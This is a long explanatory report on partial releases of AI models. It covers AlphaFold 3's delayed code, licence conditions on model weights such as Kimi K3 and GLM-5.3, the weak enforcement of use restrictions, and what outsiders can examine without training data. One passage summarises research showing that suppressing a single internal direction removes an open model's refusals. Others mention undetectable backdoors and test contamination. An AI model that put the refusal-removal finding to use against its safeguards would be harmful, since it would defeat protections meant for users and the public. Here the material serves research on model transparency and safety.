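AlphaFold 3 is a model that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and how they fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Google DeepMind built it with Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs. Anyone could download the code and weights of its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, and other researchers had extended that model to design new proteins and predict how several proteins assemble.

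*Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper on 8 May 2024 without code or weights. Readers got pseudocode (a step-by-step description of the algorithms that a computer can't run) and a website where they could try the model for non-commercial purposes. The site allowed ten predictions a day and restricted which small molecules people could enter.

Structural biologists objected at once. Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, a letter to *Nature* that more than 1,050 scientists endorsed, made several complaints:

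- One of the letter's signatories, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had not received the code despite asking repeatedly.
- Ten predictions a day were too few to verify the paper's broad claims. At that rate, a test on 400 structures would take one user 40 days.
- The site did not accept new drug-like molecules, so nobody outside could test one of the paper's central claims.
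- Turning the pseudocode into a working program of similar quality would take months, and even then it would be hard to confirm that the results matched.

The signatories accepted that companies may profit from their inventions. They objected to a company gaining the prestige of a scientific paper while giving no more detail than a company announcement would need.

*Nature*'s editor, Magdalena Skipper, told Retraction Watch that the journal allows exceptions to its code-sharing rules and weighs many factors, including biosecurity (*Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*, 2024). She listed biosecurity only as one consideration, but ASBMB's opinion piece *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source* took her to mean that it was the reason for AlphaFold3's exception. DeepMind's explanation was more commercial. The company said that a web server struck the right balance between access for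 research and its commercial interests, according to a *Nature* report quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*.

After more than 500 people had signed the letter, DeepMind announced that it would release the model, with its weights, for academic use within six months. Isomorphic Labs dates the release to 11 November 2024, six months and three days after the paper. Anyone could now download the code for non-commercial use. Getting the weights required a form and an approval that took two or three days, according to Goddard's (2024) mailing-list post, *AlphaFold 3 source code released today*. *Nature* reported that only scientists with an academic affiliation could get them. The terms quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* also cover government bodies and journalism organisations, but exclude commercial use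 of both the weights and the model's predictions.

For a hobbyist or independent tester without such an affiliation, this was a release of code without weights. The code was also incomplete. Maginative's *Google DeepMind Makes AlphaFold 3 Open Source for Academia* describes it as the inference code, which can't be used to train a new model.

Other teams had not waited for DeepMind's release. On 6 June, four weeks after the paper, Callaway (2024) reported in *Who will make AlphaFold3 open source?* that researchers were already aiming to build fully accessible versions. The Chinese company Baidu published HelixFold3 in August. In September the American start-up Chai Discovery published Chai-1 and reported that it succeeded on 77 per cent of cases in PoseBusters, a standard test of how well a model places small molecules against a protein, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. In November,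 within a week of DeepMind's release, a team at MIT published Boltz-1 with weights, training code and a licence that allows commercial use. The team reported accuracy at the level of AlphaFold 3 and estimated that AlphaFold 3 had taken about four times as much computing time to train. The OpenFold consortium, whose members had earlier rebuilt AlphaFold 2, did not publish a preview of its version until October 2025.

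Withholding both code and weights therefore protected AlphaFold 3's abilities for about four months. The letter was right that a rebuild would take months of work, but that is a short time for a model that followed years of work at DeepMind. The rebuilders had detailed pseudocode, AlphaFold 2's code to start from, and training data that came mostly from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of known structures. Withholding such data would have been a much stronger barrier, but it was far too late for that because the structures were already public. Some biosecurity researchers now propose withholding the most dangerous biological data.

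If the delay was meant to improve biosecurity, it also restricted the wrong people. Academics could not examine the model properly during those months, and afterwards anyone who wanted similar abilities without filling in DeepMind's form could download Boltz-1. The restrictions made more sense as a way to protect Isomorphic Labs' drug business, though Boltz-1 weakened that protection too, because rival drug companies could use it.

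### Google's image-personalisation method

In August 2022 a team at Google published DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person, pet or object from three to five photographs. The method fine-tunes the generator on those photographs, paired with a rare word that serves as the subject's name. If the subject is a dog, the method also trains the generator on its own pictures of dogs in general, so that it doesn't start drawing every dog as the one in the photographs. A user can then use the name to ask for pictures of that dog on a beach or in a spacesuit.

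Google published neither the code for DreamBooth nor the weights of Imagen, the image generator that the team used. But the weights of another image generator, Stable Diffusion, had become public three days before the DreamBooth paper. In September Xavier Xiao published an implementation of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion, adapted from the public code of a similar method called textual inversion. By October other programmers had reduced its memory needs enough for it to run on a good gaming graphics card.

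The withheld code took weeks to replace. A skilled programmer could write it from the paper, and each fine-tuning run took well under an hour on a data-centre chip. Nobody had to train an image generator from scratch, which would have been the expensive part.

This case resembles Doom more than AlphaFold 3 does, because people already had the large file and lacked only the program. It is also relevant to the sexual images of real people that Kapoor and colleagues examined, since personalisation is a convenient way to make a model depict a specific person. Once capable weights were public, withholding the personalisation code could delay this abuse only briefly. To prevent it, a developer would have had to act earlier, when deciding whether to publish the image generator's weights or what to train it on.

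### What an examiner can check from code alone

An examiner with the code can see what the developer did, which a paper often describes incompletely. When a team at ByteDance built Protenix, its own version of AlphaFold 3, it had to correct typographical errors and settle ambiguous steps in the published description. With DeepMind's training code, the team could have looked up each step.

The code can also reveal errors that inflate a result. Suppose a developer says it tested a model only on proteins unlike those in its training data. An examiner can read the code that separated the two sets and see whether its rule is too loose or has a bug. To find out which test proteins were too similar to the training proteins, the examiner also needs the data.

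Evaluation code is especially useful because small choices in scoring can change the result a lot. Suppose a model gets a problem right 40 per cent of the time, and the scoring program gives it five attempts and counts the problem as solved if any of them is correct. If the attempts are independent, the reported score will be 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, even though the model is no better. Someone who reads the scoring program should notice the five attempts, which a reader of the paper might miss.

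An examiner should ask which code a developer has published. Inference code shows the model's structure and how it produces an answer, but not how the developer chose the data, trained the model and calculated the scores. A company can truthfully say that its code is open while withholding the code others would need to check its main claims.

Published code doesn't show how the trained model behaves. The same code can produce a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack or one that helps readily, depending on the data and the training. Reading the code won't reveal a backdoor, private text that the model has memorised, or a kind of protein on which its predictions regularly fail. An examiner also can't confirm that the published code produced the model.

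An examiner with enough money could use the training code to train another model. If that model performed as well as the developer's, this would be good evidence that the method works. But the examiner would still need access to the developer's model to learn how it behaves.

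## Open core, dual licensing and their counterparts in AI

Software companies have long made money from programs they give away. Two of their methods, open core and dual licensing, have close counterparts in AI. Some developers publish a small model and sell access to a stronger one, and others publish a strong model with conditions attached. Companies designed these arrangements to protect their income, but some AI developers and lawmakers now also hope that licence conditions will limit misuse, which is much harder.

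### How companies earn money from free programs

Under dual licensing, a company offers the same code on two sets of terms. The Swedish company MySQL AB did this with MySQL, a database program used by many websites. Anyone could have it free under the GPL, but a firm that sold accounting software with MySQL built in would then have to give its customers the source code of the whole product. If the firm wanted to keep its own code secret, it could buy a commercial licence instead. MySQL AB did not have to withhold any code to sell these licences, because buyers paid to avoid the GPL's requirement to share their own.

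Only the copyright owner can sell such an exemption, so companies that use dual licensing usually ask outside contributors to sign over their copyright or grant the company very broad rights. In 2009, when Oracle was about to acquire MySQL, MySQL co-founder Michael Widenius started a fork called MariaDB, a separately developed program that began as a copy of MySQL's code. MariaDB could use all the code published under the GPL, but it could not sell exemptions for that code because the copyright went to Oracle.

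In open core, a company releases the basic product under an open licence and sells a fuller version. GitLab, for example, makes a program that teams use to store code, review changes and run tests. It publishes a Community Edition under the permissive MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code as long as they keep the copyright notice. Its paid Enterprise Edition comes with support and extra features, many of them for managers of large organisations, such as audit records and stricter approval rules.

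The company has to decide which features to leave out of the free edition. Few people will pay if the free edition is too good, but if it is too limited, users complain of "crippleware" and outsiders may write the missing features themselves. This happened to SugarCRM, a program for keeping track of customers. In 2013 a consultancy forked its free edition as SuiteCRM and added features like those SugarCRM charged for.

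### Tighter licences and the forks that followed

The GPL requires anyone who hands over a copy of a program it covers to share the source code. A cloud company that runs the program on its own servers and rents out access doesn't hand over a copy, so it doesn't have to share the code. By 2018 several software firms were complaining that Amazon and other cloud companies earned money from their programs this way and gave little back. The software firms responded by changing their licences.

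| Program | Change of licence | What followed | Return to an open licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018, from the AGPL to the Server Side Public License (SSPL) | Amazon launched DocumentDB, its own compatible database, in January 2019 | None known |
| Elasticsearch, a search engine | January 2021, from Apache 2.0 to a choice of the SSPL or Elastic's own licence | Amazon's fork, OpenSearch, reached its first stable release in July 2021 | August 2024, when Elastic added the AGPL as an option |
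| Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for setting up cloud servers | August 2023, from the Mozilla Public License to the Business Source License | OpenTofu joined the Linux Foundation in September 2023 and reached its first stable release in January 2024 | None known |
| Redis, a fast in-memory database | March 2024, from a BSD licence to a choice of the SSPL or Redis's own licence | The Linux Foundation launched Valkey eight days later | May 2025, when Redis added the AGPL as an option |

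The AGPL is a version of the GPL that also covers people who use a modified program over a network. The SSPL goes further by requiring anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the code of the entire service, including everything another person would need to run it. In practice a cloud company would rather buy a commercial licence or stop using the program. The Open Source Initiative ruled that the SSPL is not an open-source licence, and Debian, Fedora and Red Hat dropped MongoDB from their versions of Linux.

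None of these firms could withdraw what they had already published. OpenTofu built on the last version of Terraform released under its old licence, and Valkey did the same with Redis, both without needing permission. The original companies kept their names, their customers and the right to set terms for new versions.

A fork needs people who can maintain it. Amazon paid for OpenSearch. Amazon, Google and Oracle backed Valkey, which also had experienced Redis developers. When Redis returned to an open licence, it explained that the forks had become different enough for it to compete on product quality.

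The new licences did affect the cloud companies. Amazon moved its customers to a fork of Elasticsearch instead of selling new versions in breach of the terms. The fork was legal but took a lot of work. A licence can therefore change the behaviour of a large company that has lawyers and a reputation to protect, especially when it has a workable alternative.

Published weights stay available in the same way, but while Valkey's programmers can write the next version from the source code, people who have only a model's weights need training data and a great deal of computing power to build a new generation from scratch. They can still fine-tune the weights they have, and further training can achieve a lot. According to the model card *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai built that model on the same base as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 is under the MIT licence, so an outsider with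 enough skill and money could legally try to improve it too. Someone who wants to misuse a model doesn't need a community to maintain it, because the old weights still work as they did on the day of release.

### The free small model and the paid flagship

The AI version of open core is to publish a smaller or older model and sell access to the best one. Google publishes its Gemma models but keeps its Gemini models private, and OpenAI has published gpt-oss but sells access to its stronger GPT models. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the best models of eight companies. The top two, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were closed. Meta, once the best-known publisher of large open-weight models, was listed with a closed model, Muse Spark 1.1.

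The division is less stable than in software. In May 2026 Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship, Qwen 3.7 Max, but in July it said it would publish those of its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max. Willison (2026), a programmer who reviews new models on his blog, passes on a suggestion that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the change. A developer can also sell access to a flagship first and publish its weights soon afterwards. Moonshot AI began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November.

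AI companies also differ in what they keep back. GitLab's free edition lacks some of the paid edition's reports and controls, but it does the main job. A paid AI model is better than the free one at the main job itself, such as writing a letter or finding a flaw in a program. Open core is therefore relevant to misuse of AI in a way that it rarely is for other software, because a misuser who can't get the flagship model has a weaker tool.

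How much weaker depends on the published model, and small models have become very good. Willison notes that Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a well-equipped laptop, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis' general index in August 2026, the same as OpenAI's hosted GPT-5.6 Luna. GLM-5.2, which has about 28 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, scored 53.

Customers will pay for a model even when the weights are free, because most don't want to buy and run the hardware. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that demand for Kimi K3 was so high that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch. Publishing the weights let other companies serve the customers Moonshot AI had no capacity for, and keep the revenue. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 when the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot AI's own price. MongoDB and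 Elastic had much the same problem with Amazon.

Chinese developers have responded in two ways. DeepSeek kept its V4-Pro model under the MIT licence and raised the price of its own hosted service by 350 per cent at peak hours, according to *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. Moonshot AI, Alibaba and MiniMax added revenue thresholds to the licences of their flagship models. Smaller models often have no such threshold. Alibaba publishes the 27B version of Qwen 3.8 under Apache 2.0, and Forkast lists GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek V4-Flash under MIT.

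American companies have moved towards more permissive licences for the models they publish. Brand and Lambert (2026) note in *Latest open artifacts (#24)* that Google and Meta have both switched to Apache 2.0, while Chinese developers at the frontier have become more restrictive. One possible reason for the American shift is that a company that keeps its best model closed risks less by releasing a weaker one under a permissive licence.

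### Conditions attached to weights

Some restrictions in licences for model weights apply only to companies above a certain size, and others forbid everyone from using the model for certain purposes.

| Licence | Who must meet the extra condition | What the condition is |
|---|---|---|
| BigScience RAIL (2022) | Everyone | Avoid the listed uses, and pass the same restrictions on with any derivative |
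| Llama 2 (2023) | Companies with more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model | Ask Meta for a separate licence, which it may refuse |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue | Display the name "Kimi K2" prominently |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Model-hosting companies whose group revenue exceeds $20 million in any 12 months | Make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before commercial use |
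| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Model-hosting companies whose group revenue exceeds $10 billion in any 12 months | Pass a security review by Z.ai before commercial use |

Llama's threshold of 700 million users applied to a handful of Meta's largest competitors. Because Meta counted users on the release date, a start-up that later passed the threshold would not have needed new permission for that version. Llama's acceptable use policy applied to everyone.

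RAIL stands for Responsible AI Licence. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed the idea, and the BigScience volunteers used it for BLOOM. One clause of BLOOM's licence forbids using the model "to defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Many other licences contain similar wording. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, studied a website that lets developers assemble such a licence from 10 compulsory and 15 optional clauses. People made more than 300 licences with it in 14 months.

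RAIL licences spread quickly, but their share then fell. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reported that fewer than 1 per cent of the models on Hugging Face had an OpenRAIL licence in September 2022. *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that by January 2024 RAIL licences covered 24 per cent of models that had any licence, partly because the image generator Stable Diffusion used one. McDuff and colleagues put the share at 12.1 per cent in 2025. They counted the Llama and Gemma licences as RAIL, so Google and Meta's move to Apache 2.0 has probably reduced the share further.

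The Kimi K3 licence is the nearest thing in AI to dual licensing, since most people get the model free and large hosts have to negotiate. The threshold for having to negotiate is based on the whole group's revenue, whatever the source. As 虎嗅网 notes, a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from hosting models owes Moonshot AI nothing, while a large cloud company needs an agreement as soon as it begins to offer K3. Companies may use K3 internally without an agreement.

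Moonshot AI wants up to 30 per cent of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from K3 services, according to Reuters, as quoted in Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China's Kimi K3* (2026). At the usual price of $15 per million output tokens, Moonshot's share would be up to $4.50. The talks were at an early stage in August and might not have led to a deal.

### The GLM-5.3 licence

Z.ai's August 2026 licence for GLM-5.3 is unusual because its size threshold leads to a security review instead of a fee. Most of the text follows the MIT licence almost word for word, according to the Italian technology firm noze's *GLM-5.3*. People may use, change, fine-tune, share and sell the model. The licence covers the weights, configuration files and code for inference and training.

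The added clause applies to a company if it or any of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business and their combined revenue exceeds $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. "Model as a Service" means letting other people run inference or fine-tuning with meaningful control over the inputs, the parameters or the training data. The exceptions are products in which the model only powers particular features, and services that merely forward requests to a model hosted elsewhere.

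A company that meets both tests "must pass Z.AI's security review" before it uses the model or anything derived from it "for any commercial purpose". Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, but must do so reasonably. Brand and Lambert, who reprint the clause, add that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law defines. A company partly owned by a large cloud provider might not know whether it needs the review.

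The clause is also broader than Z.ai's description of it. In IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, Z.ai's Li Zixuan says that institutions above the threshold need a review only if they intend to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a model service. Read literally, the clause covers any commercial use by a large company that already hosts models, even if it wants GLM-5.3 only for its own programmers. A court might accept the narrower reading, but it would be safer for such a company to ask Z.ai first.

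The review could prevent some misuse. A misuser without expensive hardware may rent the model from a host, and a large host that had passed a serious review would presumably have filters and monitoring. But a misuser refused by a reviewed host could go to a smaller one, since even a host with $9 billion in revenue falls below the threshold for review. SiliconFlow, which 虎嗅网 calls China's largest independent seller of model output, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

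### Whether licences restrain misuse

A licence works best against someone the developer can find and sue, and who has something to lose in court. Large cloud companies are like this, and the hosting talks over Kimi K3 suggest that they take the terms seriously. But the law is uncertain even in their case. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that weights are probably not protected by copyright in the United States, because they are the functional product of a training program. Without copyright, the developer may have nothing to license.

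A developer could still argue that the user broke a contract, but Henderson and Lemley write that some American courts won't enforce a contract that forbids copying something copyright doesn't protect. A contract also binds only the people who agreed to it, so it may not bind someone who gets the weights or the model's outputs from another person. No court had settled these questions for AI models when Henderson and Lemley wrote, and courts outside the United States may answer them differently.

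Use policies that are separate from the licence are weaker still. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. It found that 61.4 per cent had permissive open-source licences and only 21.2 per cent referred to an acceptable use policy. Alibaba had a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' pages didn't mention it, and most of the models were licensed under Apache 2.0, which grants broad rights and doesn't restrict the purpose of use. A user who never saw the policy could reasonably say that the licence permitted what they did.

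Compliance is poor even where licence conditions are clear and easy to meet. Permissive licences require people to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 95.8 per cent of the permissively labelled models they checked lacked the full licence text. Among applications using models that did have the text and a notice, only 5.75 per cent kept the notice. Most of this is probably carelessness, but developers who overlook a text file they could copy in seconds are unlikely to give more attention to a long list of forbidden uses.

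Restrictions on use often disappear when other people build on a model. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced popular models into software projects on GitHub. It classed 35.5 per cent of the links between a model and an application as breaches of the model's licence, usually because the application had a permissive licence and left out the model's use restrictions. Only 0.4 per cent of applications that used a model under a machine-learning licence, such as Llama's or RAIL, had that kind of licence themselves.

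The study behind the 35.5 per cent figure compared licence labels and did not look for harmful uses. Many of the applications may download the model when they run instead of containing a copy, and in that case a permissive licence on the application's own code doesn't necessarily remove the conditions on the weights. The violation rate was only 3.2 per cent under a European Commission compatibility table that doesn't account for the special terms of AI licences.

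The same loss occurs between one model and the next. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced families of models on Hugging Face, in which people fine-tune one model to make another. When the licence changed, it tended to change from a restrictive one, such as the Llama, Gemma or OpenRAIL licence, to a permissive one. The new label may have no legal effect, since a person who fine-tunes a model usually can't cancel the original owner's terms. But the next user sees only the new label and has no reason to think any restrictions apply.

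Developers rarely enforce their models' terms. Henderson and Lemley found that, as of December 2024, no developer had sued anyone for breaking them, although some had suspended accounts on their own services. The makers of open image generators had obvious opportunities to sue, because people were using their models to produce sexual images of real people without consent. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue the owners of websites that offered such images, but under public law, which would apply whatever the licence allowed.

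A hosting platform can act more easily than a court. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* describes how Hugging Face removed a fine-tuned model that imitated Xi Jinping singing. Its staff cited a clause in the underlying project's licence and concluded that the model clearly had a political purpose. The case shows that a licence can give a platform a reason to remove a model, and that the rights holder may use this power against satire as readily as against serious harm.

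Developers would also have to discover a violation before they could act on it. Software can scan public code for the name of a restricted model, but it can't detect someone using the model at home to write threatening messages. McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking compliance "severely lacking". They suggest watermarks in a model's output, fingerprints that identify its weights, and a public place to report violations. These might help against a company that sells a forbidden service, but if the user is anonymous, the developer would still have to connect the output to a person.

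Hugging Face lists *GLM-5.3* (2026) as ungated, so anyone can download it without asking for access. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, points out that the real barrier is hardware, since even the most compressed version takes up 217 GB. Cornelißen also argues that someone with a suitable machine could easily have paid $20 for access to a closed model, so the release helps attackers less than the headlines suggest. But a downloaded copy comes without the filters and the risk of a ban that come with paid access.

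Criminals can ignore a licence, so it mostly deters honest people. If a licence forbids using a model to write harassing messages, a university might stop its researchers from testing how well the model writes them, even to measure the danger. Henderson and Lemley give this chilling effect on good-faith research as one reason to let courts refuse to enforce such terms. They would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly.

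Some lawmakers have instead written licence requirements into law. California's AI Transparency Act requires developers of certain generative systems to make licensees preserve the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. If a developer learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This is practical when the licensee is a known company, but revoking the licence for a downloaded model doesn't delete the file. Licences are easier to enforce on hosted services, where the developer can end access, as predicted in the 2020 proposal for behavioural licences.

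### What outsiders cannot examine

An examiner can learn a fair amount about open-core software from its public code. GitLab's paid edition is built on the free one, so a security flaw in the shared code is usually present in both. Only the features added to the paid edition are hidden from the examiner.

A flagship model doesn't contain its smaller relative in this way. The two have different weights, even if the developer trained them on similar data by similar methods. An examiner who finds a backdoor in the small model has good reason to suspect the flagship too, but finding none reveals very little about it. If the small model fails at a dangerous task, the reason may be its size, and nobody can tell from that failure how much better the flagship would do.

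Even two models of the same size and origin can differ a lot. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, but Z.ai reported scores of 24.4 for GLM-5.2 and 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks. If Z.ai had published only GLM-5.2's weights and sold access to GLM-5.3, outsiders studying those weights would have badly underestimated the model that customers were using.

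Open core therefore prevents outsiders from studying the weights of the strongest model, which probably has the most dangerous abilities. Outsiders can still send questions to the hosted service, and some developers give selected examiners deeper access. Everyone else has to rely on the developer's account of the model. A developer that publishes a small model can reduce this gap by running the same tests on both models and publishing the test materials and both sets of scores. Outsiders could then rerun the tests on the small model, and if they got similar scores, they would have somewhat more reason to trust the scores for the large one.

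## Publishing weights without training data

The most common partial release is a model's weights without the text it was trained on. Outsiders get the finished model but have to rely on the developer's account of what that text contained.

### Why developers keep the data back

Copyright is the reason for withholding training data that has the most support in law. The EU, Japan and Singapore let people copy protected works for text and data mining, which can include AI training. One participant in the forum discussion of the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of data information* pointed out that the EU exceptions cover copying but not posting the copies online. A developer could therefore lawfully train on a newspaper article but break the law by publishing the dataset that contains it. The published dataset would also have to be legal in every country where people can download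 it, not just in the country where the copying happened.

Developers also have a less respectable motive for withholding training data. Orr (2026) observes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright suits have given them a reason to be vague about their data, and this vagueness helps them in court. The publisher Like Company sued Google in Hungary, and the case reached an adviser to the EU's highest court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, dated 3 November, Szpunar (2026) found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles, and treated the questions about training as hypothetical.

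Copyright is a good reason not to republish the training text, but it doesn't justify hiding the sources, since a list of sources copies nobody's work. It also doesn't rule out controlled viewing, in which an examiner searches the data on the developer's machines without taking a copy.

Privacy justifies more secrecy for some data than for others. Medical records and users' conversations with a chatbot should stay permanently out of public view, and even a vetted examiner may need only search access to them. The privacy argument is weaker for web pages anyone can already download from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, though a cleaned dataset makes people's details easier to find.

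Competition is also a legitimate reason to withhold training data, because much of the skill in building a model is in choosing and mixing the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that publishes its data, developed new ways of selecting text for its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest model came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B after training on about a sixth as many tokens. A company with methods like these would understandably keep them from rivals. But the valuable part is the proportions and the filters, and a company can describe its sources without revealing them.

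xAI, the developer of Grok, disagrees. California has required developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data since January 2026. According to Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, the company argues that even this exposes trade secrets and forces it to speak. A federal court denied the challenge in March, and xAI is appealing. Trade secrecy seems a fair reason to refuse rivals the exact recipe, but a poor one to refuse an auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

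The remaining reason to withhold training data is that some of it may be dangerous or illegal in itself, such as detailed instructions for making a virus spread more easily. Only this reason can justify full secrecy, and only for the dangerous part. The developer can publish the rest and describe in general terms what it held back.

### Olmo beside an open-weight model

Ai2's Olmo 3.1 Think and Qwen 3 both have 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The scores below come from Ai2's own tests.

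| | Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Published | Published |
| Base model, before training in chat and reasoning | Published | Withheld |
| Checkpoints from each stage | Published | Withheld |
| Training data | Published for every stage | Withheld |
| Training code and logs | Published | Withheld |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 83.3 | 90.2 |
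| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 57.5 | 67.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 68.1 | 37.3 |

At this size, then, full openness didn't reduce ability much. That result can't be extended to the strongest open-weight models, which are many times larger and whose developers haven't published their training data. Alibaba has also moved on to Qwen 3.8, while Ai2's next fully open language model, Olmo Hybrid (March 2026), has only 7 billion parameters. Other developers have also released small models openly. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model trained on AMD's chips, whose developers published checkpoints, code and data mixtures for every stage.

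Ettinger and colleagues also report what it would cost to train a second Olmo. Their 32B model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100 chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The rule of thumb for training costs gives about $1.5 million. The $2.75 million figure is higher because it includes the whole cluster for the whole period, with crashes, tests and nine days of training in chat and reasoning. It excludes the research behind the training recipe and the extra training that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1.

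Few examiners have the $2.75 million needed to repeat the whole training run, but most don't need to. Ai2 published the checkpoints between stages, so someone who suspects the data in one stage can start from the checkpoint before it. The middle stage, 100 billion tokens of mostly mathematics, code and question-answering, took at most a day and a half on 512 chips. Repeating it without the suspect data would cost up to $37,000. Nobody outside Alibaba can do this for Qwen 3.

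### What weights alone can settle

A model's behavior is the easiest thing to check. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a project to rebuild the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, began by rerunning DeepSeek's published tests on six smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. On LiveCodeBench, every score came within about 2 points of DeepSeek's. On AIME 2024, the largest model scored 63.0 where DeepSeek had reported 70.0, a difference of only about two of the test's 30 problems. DeepSeek hadn't said how many attempts it averaged for each test, and Hugging Face thought this probably explained the differences.

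Researchers can also study a model's internal mechanisms using only its weights. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) examined 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each, they found one pattern of internal activity that controlled whether the model refused a request. Suppressing it stopped the refusals, and adding it made the model refuse harmless requests. They used their own lists of harmful and harmless instructions and needed none of the developers' data.

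An examiner can also fine-tune the model and see how it responds. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) did this in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* to measure how much a few reworded test questions in the training data raise a score. They mixed in reworded questions from MuSR, a reasoning test, at a rate of 4 in 10,000. Scores rose by 10 to 11 points on MuSR questions that were not in the fine-tuning data in any form. The result held for two Qwen models as well as for Olmo 3, although nobody outside Alibaba knows what Qwen had already been trained on. Each model's runs with and without the reworded questions started from the same weights, so any earlier exposure affected both equally.

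Finding out why a model responds as it does can be harder without its training data. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards the model for correct answers. Ettinger and colleagues cite experiments on open-weight models in which meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones. One explanation is that the undisclosed data already contained the test questions, so almost any further training led the models to produce the answers. If so, a researcher with only the weights could easily have credited the reward method by mistake.

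### What an examiner needs the data for

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data for test questions the model might already have seen, which they could do only because Ai2 had published the data. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a random 1 per cent of the earlier text, about 260 GB in total. They used software to convert each passage and test question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and to pick out the closest pairs. They then used a language model to judge whether solving the training example would be enough to solve the test question. One pair consisted of two differently worded programs for flattening a nested list.

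They found such a match for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic programming, and for 76 per cent of the problems in CodeForces, a harder test. These are minimum figures, since they checked only the closest matches. Ai2 had filtered its data to remove test questions, but its method would have removed less than 6 per cent of the CodeForces matches. The method Anthropic describes for Claude Opus 4.5 would have removed less than 1 per cent.

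They also found that at least 49.5 per cent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Ai2 reported scores, appeared word for word in the reinforcement-learning data for Olmo's Instruct models. When the team fine-tuned Olmo on copies of half the puzzles, its score rose by 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other. Ai2 has since corrected the error.

Converting the text took two days on eight H100s, or about $770 at $2 per GPU-hour, so the obstacle to doing the same for other models is access to their training data rather than cost. The comparison is a little unfair to Olmo's developer, which was caught with the answers in its training data because it let people look. Outsiders can't tell whether Qwen's scores are more inflated than Olmo's or less.

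Without the training data, an examiner can only partly determine what text a model has memorised. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested models on books they had copies of. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. This method works for a text that the examiner already has and suspects the model has memorised. To find out whose private letters a model can recite, an examiner would need the training data to find the letters and compare them with the model's output.

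Weights are enough to measure a bias, but not to trace it to particular text. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published a set of models along with their training data in its original order. They then went back to a late checkpoint, swapped masculine pronouns for feminine ones in the last 7 per cent of the training text, and trained again from there. The resulting models showed less gender stereotyping, which is direct evidence that the pronouns had contributed. With weights alone, a researcher could show that fine-tuning reduces the bias, but that wouldn't identify its cause.

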